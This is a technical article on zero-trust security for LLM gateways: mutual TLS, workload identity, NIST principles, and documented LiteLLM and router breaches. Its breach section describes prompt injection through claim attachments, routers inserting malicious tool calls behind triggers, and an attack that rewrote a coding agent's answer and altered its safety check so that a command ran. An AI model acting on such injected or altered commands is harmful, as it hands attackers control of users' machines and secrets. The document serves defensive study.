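# Zero-trust access control for LLM gateways: mutual TLS, hardware attestation and policy-as-code

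## What an LLM gateway does and what zero trust asks of it

An LLM gateway is a server that sits between an organisation's applications and the large language models (LLMs) they use. Applications send their requests to the gateway, which checks each one, forwards it to a model and passes the answer back. The model may run on the organisation's own machines or belong to a provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that serves models over its own programming interface (API). This kind of server has several names, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it an LLM API router.

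Most organisations install a gateway for convenience and cost control. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, gives applications one endpoint for more than 100 providers, and its administrators can set a list of models, a budget and a rate limit for each user, team or project. Other gateways include OpenRouter, Cloudflare AI Gateway and Portkey (Wang and Tian, 2026, *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*). Every request passes through the gateway, so it is also the obvious place to control access. Under the zero-trust principle, a request's network location is no reason to trust it, and every request must be authenticated and authorised.

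From here on, the example is an invented insurer. Its claims handlers work in a program called the claims service, which uses language models for two jobs. It summarises medical records with a model on the insurer's own servers (the records model), and it drafts letters and other general text with a provider's model. Both kinds of request go through one gateway, which the insurer runs. The insurer's one firm rule is that medical records must never reach the provider.

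### Keys, certificates and tokens

A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner can give to anyone. The owner can sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

A certificate is a file that binds a public key to a name, such as the gateway's host name. A certificate authority (CA) signs the file after checking that the applicant is entitled to the name. Software that holds the CA's public key can then verify certificates from machines it has never contacted. Public CAs serve the open internet, and a company can run its own CA for internal machines.

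In Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https", the server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two sides then agree on fresh secret keys and encrypt everything that follows. TLS usually authenticates only the server, so the client has to prove its identity in some other way.

With LLM APIs, that other way is usually an API key, a long random string that the client sends with each request and the server looks up in a table. An API key is a bearer token, which means it works for whoever holds it. A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a small record, with fields such as the caller's name and an expiry time, that an issuer signs with its private key. The server can check the signature without a database lookup, and it rejects the token after the expiry time. A JWT is also a bearer token unless it is tied to a private key that the caller holds.

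Authentication establishes who is calling, which in the example means confirming that a request comes from the claims service. Authorisation decides whether that caller may do what it asks, such as sending this text to this model. Attestation is signed evidence, rooted in hardware, of what software a machine has loaded. If an intruder alters the code of the claims service, the altered program still has the old key and passes authentication, but attestation is meant to expose the change. Attestation only identifies the program, and somebody still has to establish that the program is benign, a distinction Xie and colleagues draw between code identity and benignity.

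### One request through the gateway

Suppose a claims handler asks for a summary of a hospital report. The claims service opens a TLS connection to the gateway and sends the report inside a prompt, with an API key in the request header. LiteLLM calls this a virtual key because the gateway issues it and no provider accepts it.

LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes the next steps. The gateway looks for the key in a cache, then, if necessary, in a database, and checks that it is valid and within its budget. It then limits requests and tokens (the word fragments that models process) per minute, with separate limits for the whole server, the key, the user and the team. Next, a component called the router picks a deployment of the requested model. The gateway translates the request into the model server's format, opens a second connection and sends it. For the provider's model, it also attaches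 the insurer's provider key, which the claims service never holds. The answer comes back along the same path, and background tasks write the cost and logs only after the gateway has returned it.

The router can also change a request's destination. When a call fails, LiteLLM first retries within the same model group, a set of deployments that share one model name. If the retries fail, it moves to the next group on a fallback list in its configuration. If an administrator at the insurer lists the provider's model as a fallback for the records model, medical records will leave the company whenever the internal server goes down, even without an attack. Wang and Tian treat fallback as a matter for authorisation. In their design, the client states separately where a request may start and where it may go after a failure.

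The two connections are encrypted separately, and the first ends at the gateway. Xie and colleagues build their argument on this fact. During each request, the prompt, the response and any tool inputs and outputs exist as plaintext inside the gateway. This is by design, since the gateway could not otherwise translate formats or filter content. Encrypting both connections therefore gives no protection against the gateway itself, and a client cannot tell from outside whether it has received the model's exact answer or a substitute.

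### What the gateway holds

The provider keys are the most valuable credentials in the gateway because a thief can use them directly at the provider, where none of the gateway's limits apply. A stolen virtual key gives access only to one caller's models, up to that caller's budget.

The gateway's database contains much of the rest. LiteLLM's *What is stored in the DB* lists tables for virtual keys and their permissions, users, teams, budgets, model configurations and a log of every API request with its token usage, spend and timing. An audit log of configuration changes is on by default only with an enterprise licence, so an insurer on the free version would have no audit-log record of who added the fallback described above unless it had switched the log on.

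Prompts and responses pass through the gateway's memory on every request, and its settings determine whether they are stored. LiteLLM can save them in its database as part of its spend logs, but this option is off by default. The gateway can also send logs to outside monitoring tools such as Langfuse and Datadog. According to LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs*, the setting that drops metadata fields from stored log rows does not change what those tools receive, so the insurer has to check the database and each outside tool separately.

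Budgets also depend on the database. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns that without a connected database the global budget check "fails open", meaning the gateway logs one warning at startup and then keeps serving requests past the limit. Engineers often prefer this behaviour for a spending cap, so that an accounting outage does not stop the business, but it would be a serious fault in an access rule.

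### A model of one's own and a provider's API

The insurer's two routes differ in how much it can control beyond the gateway. It owns the server that runs the records model, so it can require a certificate from every client, restrict the network around the machine and demand attestation of the software on it. Some organisations have to host their own models. ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a report on US federal agencies, notes that many missions run in disconnected, low-bandwidth or classified environments where external services are not feasible, so agencies are investing in offline and on-premises models.

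On the provider route, the insurer gets an HTTPS endpoint, a credential and any further controls the provider sells. Xie and colleagues design for this situation. Their provider does not attest its machines or sign its responses, and they assume it is honest. Once a prompt leaves the gateway, the insurer relies on a contract with the provider and has no technical means of inspection.

If the insurer hosts the model itself, it has to patch and guard the model server, and an intruder inside its network may be able to reach that server without going through the gateway.

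### Zero trust according to NIST

The standard reference on zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207. It starts from the failure of perimeter defence. Organisations traditionally guarded the border of their network and gave broad access to anyone who had logged in inside it, so an attacker who crossed the border could move from machine to machine. Zero trust assumes that the attacker is already inside. It aims to make an accurate decision about each request and to grant no more access than the task needs (least privilege).

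Zero trust is older than its name, which John Kindervag coined at the research firm Forrester. Google's BeyondCorp is the best-known early deployment. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, described how Google was abolishing its privileged internal network and moving company applications onto the internet. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, described how gateways get a yes-or-no decision from a central engine, based on the state of the device, the user's credentials and the resource in question.

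NIST sets out seven tenets. The right-hand column applies each of them to the insurer.

| Tenet | At the insurer's gateway |
|---|---|
| Every data source and computing service is a resource | Both models, the provider account and the gateway's database all need access rules |
| All communication is secure, wherever it takes place | The claims service encrypts and authenticates its connection even inside the same data centre |
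| Access is per session and least-privilege | Permission to use the provider's model gives no access to the records model |
| Policy is dynamic | A decision can depend on the caller, its software, the time and its recent behaviour |
| The organisation measures the integrity of its machines | The insurer checks what the gateway and the model server have loaded |
| Checks come before access, and recur | No prompt reaches a model before a decision, and long sessions face new checks |
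| The organisation collects data and learns from it | Records of requests, refusals and configuration changes inform the next version of the rules |

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal that few deployments will meet in full, and their wording leaves some room over how often to check a caller. They define zero trust in terms of decisions per request, but their third tenet refers to sessions and allows for a caller who was evaluated only "sometime recently". The difference is large at an LLM gateway, because one connection or key can carry thousands of prompts with very different contents. A single check at the start of a session would cover both the first prompt, for a letter to a customer, and the ten-thousandth, which might contain a medical record.

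The same problem arises with roles. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, a 2025 survey, argues against simple role-based access control because a verified role then justifies broad trust. It proposes access control that considers context, for example by letting a model read certain data only during a particular task.

### Decision point, enforcement point and gateway

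NIST divides access control between two components. The policy decision point evaluates the rules, and the policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection to the resource. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by issuing session credentials and instructing the enforcement point.

An LLM gateway is an enforcement point, most similar to what Rose and colleagues call the resource portal, a single gateway in front of a group of resources. Much of this arrangement's appeal is that clients need no special software. But the organisation learns little about the client machines and can examine them only while they are connected, and the portal is a visible target for denial-of-service attacks.

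In a product such as LiteLLM, the decision point is in the same server and consists of the checks on keys, budgets and model lists. An organisation can also move the decisions to a separate engine with its own policy language, such as Open Policy Agent or Cedar. Neither arrangement can apply the insurer's main rule unless something marks which text is a medical record. ATARC reports that gaps in data classification and tagging make it hard for federal agencies to enforce any policy on what enters an AI system.

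The other components of NIST's model also have counterparts. The public key infrastructure issues certificates to the claims service, the gateway and the model server. The identity management system stores the accounts of claims handlers and programs. A monitoring system reports on the state of each machine, and attestation can supply it with evidence that does not require trusting the machine's own software.

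NIST calls the area behind an enforcement point an implicit trust zone and compares it to an airport's departure area, where everyone is trusted because everyone has passed the same security check. The enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond its own position, so the zone should be as small as possible. At the insurer, the zone begins behind the gateway. If the records model answers any machine that can reach it over the network, the zone includes the whole internal network. If it answers only a caller that proves it holds the gateway's private key, the zone shrinks to the model server and the gateway.

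A gateway also leaves some access decisions to the applications that call it. SecurityBrief Asia quotes a commentator on the US National Security Agency's zero-trust guidance who complains that many organisations treat the identity provider or a proxy as the only place where access is decided, although every application also makes and enforces access decisions. The claims service, for example, determines which handler may open which patient's file before it builds a prompt. If it gets that wrong, the gateway receives a well-formed request from a legitimate caller. Concentrating control in one server also creates a risk already seen in industrial equipment, where *Prezta* (2026) points out that a vulnerability in an application gateway gives unrestricted access to the devices behind it.

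### Five adversaries

Which control helps depends on who is attacking and what that person already has. Five adversaries cover the cases that matter for the insurer.

The outsider has no account or credentials and can only reach what the insurer exposes to the internet. Authentication at the gateway is the main defense against this adversary, provided the gateway's software has no flaw that lets a caller skip it. But the outsider can also reach the language model by filing a claim, which anyone can do. A document attached to the claim may contain text that makes the model follow the writer's instructions (prompt injection), and the claims service delivers that text under its own valid credentials.

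The low-privilege user has a real account with narrow rights, such as a temporary worker whose key allows only the provider's model and a small budget. This user wants access to other models, other people's logs or an administrator's powers. Authentication succeeds because the account is valid, so authorisation has to block these requests.

A credential thief has copied a key or token, perhaps from a laptop or a code repository. If the credential is a bearer token, the gateway cannot tell the thief's requests from the owner's by the credential alone. Short lifetimes limit how long the thief can use a stolen credential. If the credential works only with a private key, the copy is useless unless the thief also obtains that private key.

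The malicious gateway operator administers the gateway software. At the insurer, this would be an employee or contractor; with a commercial gateway, it would be the company that sells the service. The operator can read prompts, alter responses, change routes and edit the logs that should record these actions. Wang and Tian cite a measurement of 428 commodity LLM routers, some of which had inserted malicious code into the tool calls they returned to clients. Better caller authentication doesn't prevent these attacks, because the attacker controls the program that performs it.

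The host administrator controls the operating system, the disks and the hypervisor that runs the virtual machines on the computer hosting the gateway or model server. They may work for a cloud company and have no account on the gateway. With access to the machine's memory, they can copy provider keys and plaintext prompts while the gateway handles them. Xie and colleagues treat the operator and host administrator as one adversary, but at many organisations they are different people with different employers, and a control that stops one may not stop the other. Removing the operator's login doesn't prevent the host administrator from reading the host's memory. A trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the host in hardware, prevents the host administrator from reading that program's memory, but an operator who can choose which program runs inside it can choose one that copies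 the prompts out.

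## How LLM gateways have been breached

Many failures of LLM gateways, such as servers with no login, leaked keys and missing permission checks, are familiar from older web software. They do more damage at a gateway because whoever controls it can read and rewrite everything that passes between an application and a model.

### Missing authentication

Ollama is an open-source program for running language models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes how often this happens. Over 293 days, researchers at the security company SentinelOne and at Censys, which scans the internet, made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

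The number open on any one day was much smaller. More than a third of the hosts (36%) appeared in the data only once, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. SentinelLABS describes the persistent hosts as "often lacking authentication", so some of them may have required it.

Anyone who finds an open server can run their own work on it while the owner pays for the electricity. About 48% of the hosts also advertised tool calling, which lets the model request actions such as running code or querying another program. Some appeared to have a document store connected to the model, and a stranger could ask such a model what the documents contain. If the insurer exposed its records model this way, an outsider could query it directly and bypass the gateway's checks.

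Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found nearly one in ten public LiteLLM instances still accepted the default key. Because that key is publicly known, these gateways are almost as open as ones that require no credential. Wiz also found a flaw in LiteLLM that let callers bypass authentication.

### Stolen credentials

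For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) leaked one of their own OpenAI keys to see what would happen to it. According to Crosley's detailed account of the paper, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), they posted it on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators frequent. The key was then used to generate 100 million tokens with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, enough for 100,000 of the insurer's letters at 1,000 tokens each. It was also used in more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes and runs code on a developer's machine. The experiment proves that the key was abused and may have been resold, but the researchers could not always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of resellers had used it.

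Their second experiment is better evidence of a resale chain. They set up decoy gateways with known flaws or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts and, Crosley writes, eventually became part of relay paths that served real coding agents. They handled about 2 billion tokens, and the traffic contained 99 credentials from 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking its user. Users of resold access can therefore lose their secrets to whoever runs the next server in the chain. They cannot see that server because they configure only the first one.

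Prices for stolen access are harder to document. HackingPassion, a website that sells a hacking course, reports that access to exposed Ollama servers sells at a 50% discount. The same page attributes the exposure to Ollama's default settings, which contradicts SentinelLABS, so the figure is at best a rough indication.

Thieves also target gateways, since one machine may hold keys for many providers. *InferD* (2026), a study that used decoy AI servers, describes a credential-stealing program that gave priority to LiteLLM processes. The program looked for about 80 named secrets, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS, and could recognise keys with unfamiliar names by their format. It would also have used the host's cloud identity to open separate secret stores. Moving a provider key from a configuration file to such a store gives limited protection if the gateway's own identity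 can open the store. The decoys recorded the program without running it, so the capture is evidence of what the thief wanted but not of how often the method works.

### Broken authorisation

In 2026, several teams of researchers found that LiteLLM let accounts with few rights do an administrator's work.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of three flaws. The first involved the list of functions that a LiteLLM virtual key can carry, which is meant to restrict what the key may call. In the affected versions, ordinary users could write this list, and one check also treated it as a source of new rights. The second (CVE-2026-47102) let users change their own role when editing their account record. The third let administrators' custom filtering code escape its sandbox and act on the server. Obsidian Security rated the whole chain 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

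A successful attacker would have had every provider key. LiteLLM encrypts the keys in its database, but the secret that decrypts them is on the same host. The attacker could also have read all prompts and responses and changed them in transit. Obsidian Security demonstrated this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, connected through a compromised gateway. The researchers replaced the model's answer with their own command and altered the automatic safety check so that the command would pass. They gained control of the developer's machine after the developer typed only "hello". This attack needs no prompt injection, because the attacker writes the model's answer directly.

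Each layer of LiteLLM's code relied on an earlier layer's checks, so bypassing one exposed the rest. Obsidian Security reported the flaws on 19 February 2026. A first patch followed within days, but the complete fix came only with version 1.83.14, which Obsidian Security dates to 25 April and The Hacker News (2026), using GitHub's listing, dates to 2 May. Even in later versions, an administrator can run programs on the server by design, and Obsidian Security advises organisations to treat that role as equal to control of the host.

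On 13 October 2026 the security company Check Point published two more LiteLLM flaws, which Infosecurity Magazine summarised. The first, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing permission check that let any user change the gateway's running configuration and possibly take full control of the gateway. The second, CVE-2026-59823, let a user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and so obtain provider keys. Version 1.83.9 contains both fixes.

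Müller found the configuration flaw for the consultancy SEC Consult on 24 February (*Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM*). OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists it as fixed in version 1.83.0, which restricted the function to administrators. Crosley dates version 1.83.9 to 17 April, so anyone who updated promptly would have had both fixes about six months before Check Point's post.

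But an insurer that stopped at 1.83.9 would still have been vulnerable to part of the Obsidian chain, which needed 1.83.14, and to CVE-2026-84377, which LiteLLM published in August. This flaw again let any authenticated user make the gateway send its provider keys to an outside server, and the earliest release with a fix is 1.88.6. Crosley traces both key leaks to LiteLLM checking requests against a list of forbidden parameters, which was incomplete each time. A list of permitted parameters would also block the ones nobody thought to forbid.

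On the affected versions, an attacker with a stolen virtual key could therefore also obtain the provider keys. Crosley advises treating every virtual key as a credential for the provider keys behind it, and replacing the provider keys if anyone untrusted held a virtual key on an affected release.

### Compromised software

In March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. They collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, as Fu, Li and colleagues report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

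Accounts differ on how the attackers did this. Liu and colleagues describe it as dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches a public package instead of a private one with the same name. Crosley traces it to a PyPI publishing token that attackers stole through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. His account fits better with the malicious code appearing under LiteLLM's own name and version numbers. It is also worse for customers, because an organisation that checked the package's name and source would have found both correct.

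Authentication and access rules would not have protected the insurer's keys, because the malicious code ran inside the gateway. Attestation would have correctly shown that the gateway was running version 1.82.8, but not that this version was malicious.

Attackers can also alter a gateway after a clean installation. LiteLLM loads plug-ins called callbacks from its configuration file and runs them on every request. According to Obsidian Security, these callbacks do not appear in the administrators' web interface, so an intruder can leave behind one that reads every prompt. An insurer that checked only the package version would miss the change. Obsidian recommends verifying the deployed code as well as the configuration.

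It is unclear how many organisations such a compromise could reach. Infosecurity Magazine reports almost 100,000 LiteLLM downloads a month. Fu and colleagues count over 240 million downloads from Docker Hub, a public store of ready-to-run software images, a total that would take about 200 years to reach at the magazine's rate. The two figures may cover different channels. Both count downloads rather than organisations, and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

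### Dishonest operators

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published the measurement of 428 routers that Wang and Tian cite. They bought access to 28 routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify storefronts, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they opened an account with each router and connected a sandboxed coding agent to it. The agent worked on realistic programming tasks and executed every tool call the router returned, while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also let the routers see planted AWS credentials, whose later use they could detect, and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

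| Behaviour | Paid routers (of 28) | Free routers (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the insertion behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

Of the two routers with a trigger, one handled the first 50 requests normally, and the other attacked only when the agent was running commands without approval on Rust or Go projects. Both would have passed a short trial. The counts are therefore minimums, and they omit any operator who copied prompts without changing anything.

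The sample covers the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran one of two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues left out enterprise and invitation-only services and did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM. The rate of 9 in 428, about 2%, is therefore weak evidence about established commercial gateways, and weaker still about the insurer's own staff. Finding one bad router among the 28 paid ones is also not enough to tell whether paid routers are safer than free ones.

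Liu and colleagues then tested, on synthetic data, three defences that a client can add without the provider's help. The best was a gate that blocks commands that download from unapproved domains or install unapproved packages. Crosley reports that it stopped all 1,000 attack samples and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. In a simple further test, an attacker who had planned for the gate got past it every time. The second defence scored tool calls for suspicious features. It caught 89.0% of plain insertions but only about half of the disguised ones, and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. The third, a tamper-resistant log, does not prevent attacks but lets a client work out afterwards which sessions a bad router handled.

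Coding agents offer little protection against a hostile router. Fu and colleagues inserted 400 malicious samples into the traffic of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Some replaced the whole response, while the subtlest rewrote the explanation to match an added command. Without extra safeguards, the agents stopped none of them, however subtle or obvious. A list of permitted commands and a review by a second model both helped, but neither stopped every attack. The tests assumed that the router was hostile, so they don't measure how common such routers are.

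None of these safeguards can establish that a command came from the model. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses so that clients can detect changes, but they found no major provider that does. Mutual TLS would confirm that the client had reached its chosen gateway, but the gateway could still alter the response. Signing responses would also not protect secrets in the prompt, which the gateway operator sees before the provider does. Xie and colleagues instead run the gateway in a trusted execution environment that the client can verify.

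### Substituted models and unexplained charges

An operator can also cheat by charging for an expensive model and answering with a cheap one. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this at 20 services that resell OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Ten charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more.

For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss. They put each question to the resellers and to the official API five times and compared the scores. Seven of the ten cheaper services differed noticeably from the official model, compared with two of the ten more expensive ones. This difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers did not choose the services at random. But some individual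 gaps were too large to be due to chance. At one cheap service, the supposed Claude Opus 5 scored 41%, while the official model scored 100%.

The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of service and model. Nine differed from the official model both times, and seven changed category. One service that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round but fell about 25 percentage points behind in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, but answered the same question correctly on other attempts. This would make sense if some of the traffic went to an older model.

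Wu and colleagues do not claim to have proved that resellers substituted models, because a reseller can also lower a genuine model's score by adding hidden instructions, changing settings or refusing more questions. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5's correct answers rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusing. A good score also does not prove that a reseller is honest. When the researchers simulated a service that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the substitution in only 4.0% of runs. The detection rate rose to 77.7% when half of the answers were replaced.

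The bills gave a clearer signal. For one identical question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while three services reported more than 4,400. Across the test, five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens per request. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of these five, which had charged for the extra tokens. The service may have added a long hidden prompt or miscounted, and a customer couldn't tell which from the bill.

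Wu and colleagues found no confirmed malicious insertions in 3,332 responses. This is consistent with the larger study, because at a rate of 2%, a sample of 20 services would contain fewer than one malicious router on average, and the test never executed a tool call that might have set off a trigger. Four services returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them, so clients have to enforce that restriction themselves.

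### Five failure classes

These cases fall into five failure classes, and a control must pass a different test for each. The classes do not match the five adversaries one to one. For example, an outsider who gets a malicious release onto the insurer's gateway gains much of an operator's power without an account.

| Failure class | What a control has to do |
|---|---|
| Missing authentication | Turn away callers without a valid credential on every path to the gateway and the model server |
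| Stolen credentials | Make a copied credential useless, or limit what it can do and for how long |
| Broken authorisation | Hold a valid account to its own rights, even if one check in the gateway has a bug |
| Compromised software | Keep malicious or altered code from handling requests, or expose it quickly |
| Dishonest operators | Stop the people who run the gateway or its host from reading or changing traffic, or let the client detect it |

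## Mutual TLS between clients, gateway and model server

In mutual TLS (mTLS), the client and server each present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key. This blocks callers without a certificate before they can send a prompt, and prevents anyone from using a copied certificate without its key.

The insurer would use mTLS from the claims service to the gateway and again from the gateway to the records model, so that an intruder on the internal network cannot bypass the gateway. If the model server cannot check client certificates itself, a small proxy on the same machine can, provided the server accepts connections only from that proxy. On the provider route, client certificates work only if the provider accepts them.

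### The handshake

A TLS connection opens with an exchange of messages called the handshake. Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, a minor update of the 2018 standard, specifies the current form of TLS 1.3. When the claims service connects to the gateway, the handshake runs as follows.

1. The claims service sends a ClientHello, which contains a random number, the ciphers it supports and a fresh public key for this connection only.
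2. The gateway answers with a ServerHello, which contains its choice of cipher, its own random number and its own fresh public key. Each side combines its fresh private key with the other side's public key and arrives at the same secret. Both derive encryption keys from that secret and encrypt everything that follows.
3. The gateway sends a CertificateRequest, which asks the client to authenticate. Ordinary TLS leaves this message out.
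4. The gateway sends its Certificate, a CertificateVerify message containing a signature, and a Finished message.
5. The claims service checks all three and sends its own Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished. It can then send a prompt.

The signature in the CertificateVerify message proves identity. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018) requires each side to sign 64 spaces, a fixed label, a zero byte and a hash of the handshake up to that point. The label differs between client and server, so nobody can pass off a server's signature as a client's. The Finished message is a checksum over the whole handshake that can only be computed with the connection's shared secret, so it confirms that the signer also holds the encryption keys.

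The claims service's certificate is not secret. The service sends it to any server that asks, so a thief can easily copy it. The thief can then open a connection to the gateway and present the certificate, but must also sign a hash that covers the random number and fresh key the gateway has just chosen. The thief can't produce that signature without the private key, and can't reuse an old one because it covers a different handshake.

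### What the gateway has established

The gateway must also decide whether to trust the certificate. *Looma* (Ma and Honda, 2026) describes how each side first verifies the other's certificate with the CA's public key, then uses the public key in that certificate to check the CertificateVerify signature. Many organisations keep their root CA offline and issue certificates through an intermediate CA, in which case the gateway follows a chain of signatures from the claims service's certificate up to a root it trusts. The gateway also checks the certificate's validity dates and its extended key usage field, which lists the purposes the certificate may serve.

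A valid certificate chain shows only that the insurer's CA issued the certificate to somebody. As Rescorla points out, the TLS standard lets the people who build on it decide how to interpret certificates, so the gateway needs its own list of permitted names. Without one, the program that manages the office printers could use its valid certificate to query the records model.

These checks establish that the other end of the connection holds the private key for a certificate in the claims service's name, but not which claims handler is using the service. If the gateway still uses virtual keys for budgets and model lists, it should also check that the virtual key and the certificate belong to the same caller. Otherwise a program could pass both checks with its own certificate and a virtual key stolen from another caller.

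Two TLS settings can remove much of this protection. A server can request a client certificate but accept the connection without one, so the administrator must make the certificate compulsory. TLS also allows session resumption, in which the client opens a new connection using a secret from an earlier one, and neither side sends a certificate. An attacker who copies that secret from the claims service's memory can therefore connect as the service without its private key. To limit this risk, the gateway can refuse to resume a session once the original certificate has expired.

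### Identities for programs

Operators must give every program a name, a private key and a certificate, and replace the key and certificate before the certificate expires. This is hard to do by hand when programs run in containers, which are packaged copies that start, stop and move between machines many times a day. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open standards for this task, and SPIRE is its reference implementation.

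A SPIFFE ID is a structured name. The insurer could give the claims service this one:

`spiffe://insurer.example/ns/claims/sa/claims-service`

The first part, `insurer.example`, is the trust domain, where all programs rely on the same authority. The rest follows a common pattern for Kubernetes, a system for running containers, and kube-dojo's *Workload Identity with SPIFFE/SPIRE* gives an example. `ns` stands for the namespace, a group of related programs, and `sa` for the service account under which the program runs. The name contains no machine or network address, so it stays the same when the program moves.

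*Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) lists four more parts of the standard. An SVID is the document that proves a program's right to its SPIFFE ID, either an X.509 certificate (the kind TLS ordinarily uses) or a JWT. A program gets its SVID through the Workload API, an interface on its own machine. The trust bundle is the set of CA public keys used to check other programs' SVIDs. Federation lets two trust domains exchange bundles, so if the insurer and a hospital federated, each could verify the other's programs without sharing a CA.

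SPIRE has a central server, which signs certificates, and an agent on each machine. The agent first proves to the server which machine it is on. When the claims service asks for its identity, the agent looks up which process is calling and queries the operating system, Kubernetes or the container software about it. If the answers match an entry that an administrator has registered, the agent hands over the certificate and private key. The claims service needs no password, and *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes that the Workload API is unauthenticated by design. If a password were required, something would first have to deliver it safely to the service.

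SPIRE calls both checks attestation, but neither requires evidence from hardware. The agent relies on what the operating system reports, so an intruder who controls that system can give the agent false information and obtain the certificate of any program SPIRE expects on that machine. The SPIRE server is an even better target, because whoever controls its signing key can issue a certificate in any name. By default the server acts as its own CA, though SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a plug-in that connects it to an organisation's existing CA.

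SPIRE's certificates last one hour by default, and the agent replaces them after half that time, according to *workload identity in a hurry* (2026). At that rate, 10,000 programs would need 20,000 certificates an hour, or between five and six a second. Zeng and Zhang's *From Adoption to Innovation* describes one limit of the in-house CA that LinkedIn used before SPIRE: its server handled every certificate request directly, which limited its throughput.

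### Revocation and short lifetimes

If a thief gets both the certificate and its private key, the insurer needs to stop the certificate from working, which it can do in three ways.

| Method | What the gateway does | How long the stolen key works |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate revocation list (CRL) | Downloads the CA's signed list of cancelled certificates at intervals | Until someone notices the theft and the gateway has the new list |
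| Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) | Asks the CA about one certificate and may store the answer for a while | Until someone notices the theft and the stored answer expires |
| Short lifetime | Checks the expiry date | Until the certificate expires, whether or not anyone notices |

A gateway that downloads the revocation list once a day may accept a revoked certificate for almost a day. The delay before revocation is usually longer, because nobody revokes a certificate until they know about the theft. If the insurer used one-year certificates and never discovered the copy, the thief could have up to a year. With SPIRE's defaults, the thief would have between 30 and 60 minutes, because that is how long the certificate in use at any moment has left.

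With both CRL and OCSP, a gateway that cannot reach the CA must also either accept certificates it has not checked or turn away every caller. Short lifetimes avoid that choice when a caller connects, but they make the issuing system critical. With renewal at 30 minutes, the SPIRE server can be down for half an hour before programs already running begin to lose their certificates.

The one-hour limit restricts only certificates copied to another machine, because an intruder who stays on the original machine can collect each new certificate as it arrives. A connection can also outlast its certificate, because TLS checks the certificate only during the handshake. If the claims service opens a connection at 10:00 with a certificate that expires at 10:30, that connection may carry prompts all day unless the gateway closes it. The insurer should therefore set a maximum age for connections. In an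 emergency, the quickest remedy is to remove the claims service from the list of permitted names, provided the gateway checks the list on every request and not just at the handshake.

### Public certificate authorities leave client authentication

Public CAs used to issue certificates that a machine could use both as a server and as a client, but began phasing them out in 2026. Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication Certificate Support* (2025) describes how the free CA planned to drop client authentication from its certificates. The last exception, for existing users, expired on 8 July 2026.

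The pressure came from Google Chrome, which trusts only the CAs on its own list. Ristić, in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*, traces the change to the February 2025 version of Chrome's rules, which set a deadline of 15 June 2026. *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) phases in the change over a longer period. Intermediate CAs disclosed on or after 15 June 2026 may be used only for server authentication, and from 15 March 2027 the same limit applies to every new certificate under a root on Chrome's list.

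The policy explicitly exempts private CAs that serve a single organisation, so it does not affect the insurer's SPIRE certificates or mTLS between the claims service, the gateway and the records model. Connections between companies are more likely to break. Suppose a hospital sends reports to the insurer over mTLS and identifies itself with its website's public certificate. The connection will fail when the hospital renews that certificate, because the new one will not list client authentication among its purposes. DigiCert, another public CA, tells customers who use its public certificates for mTLS that they must act.

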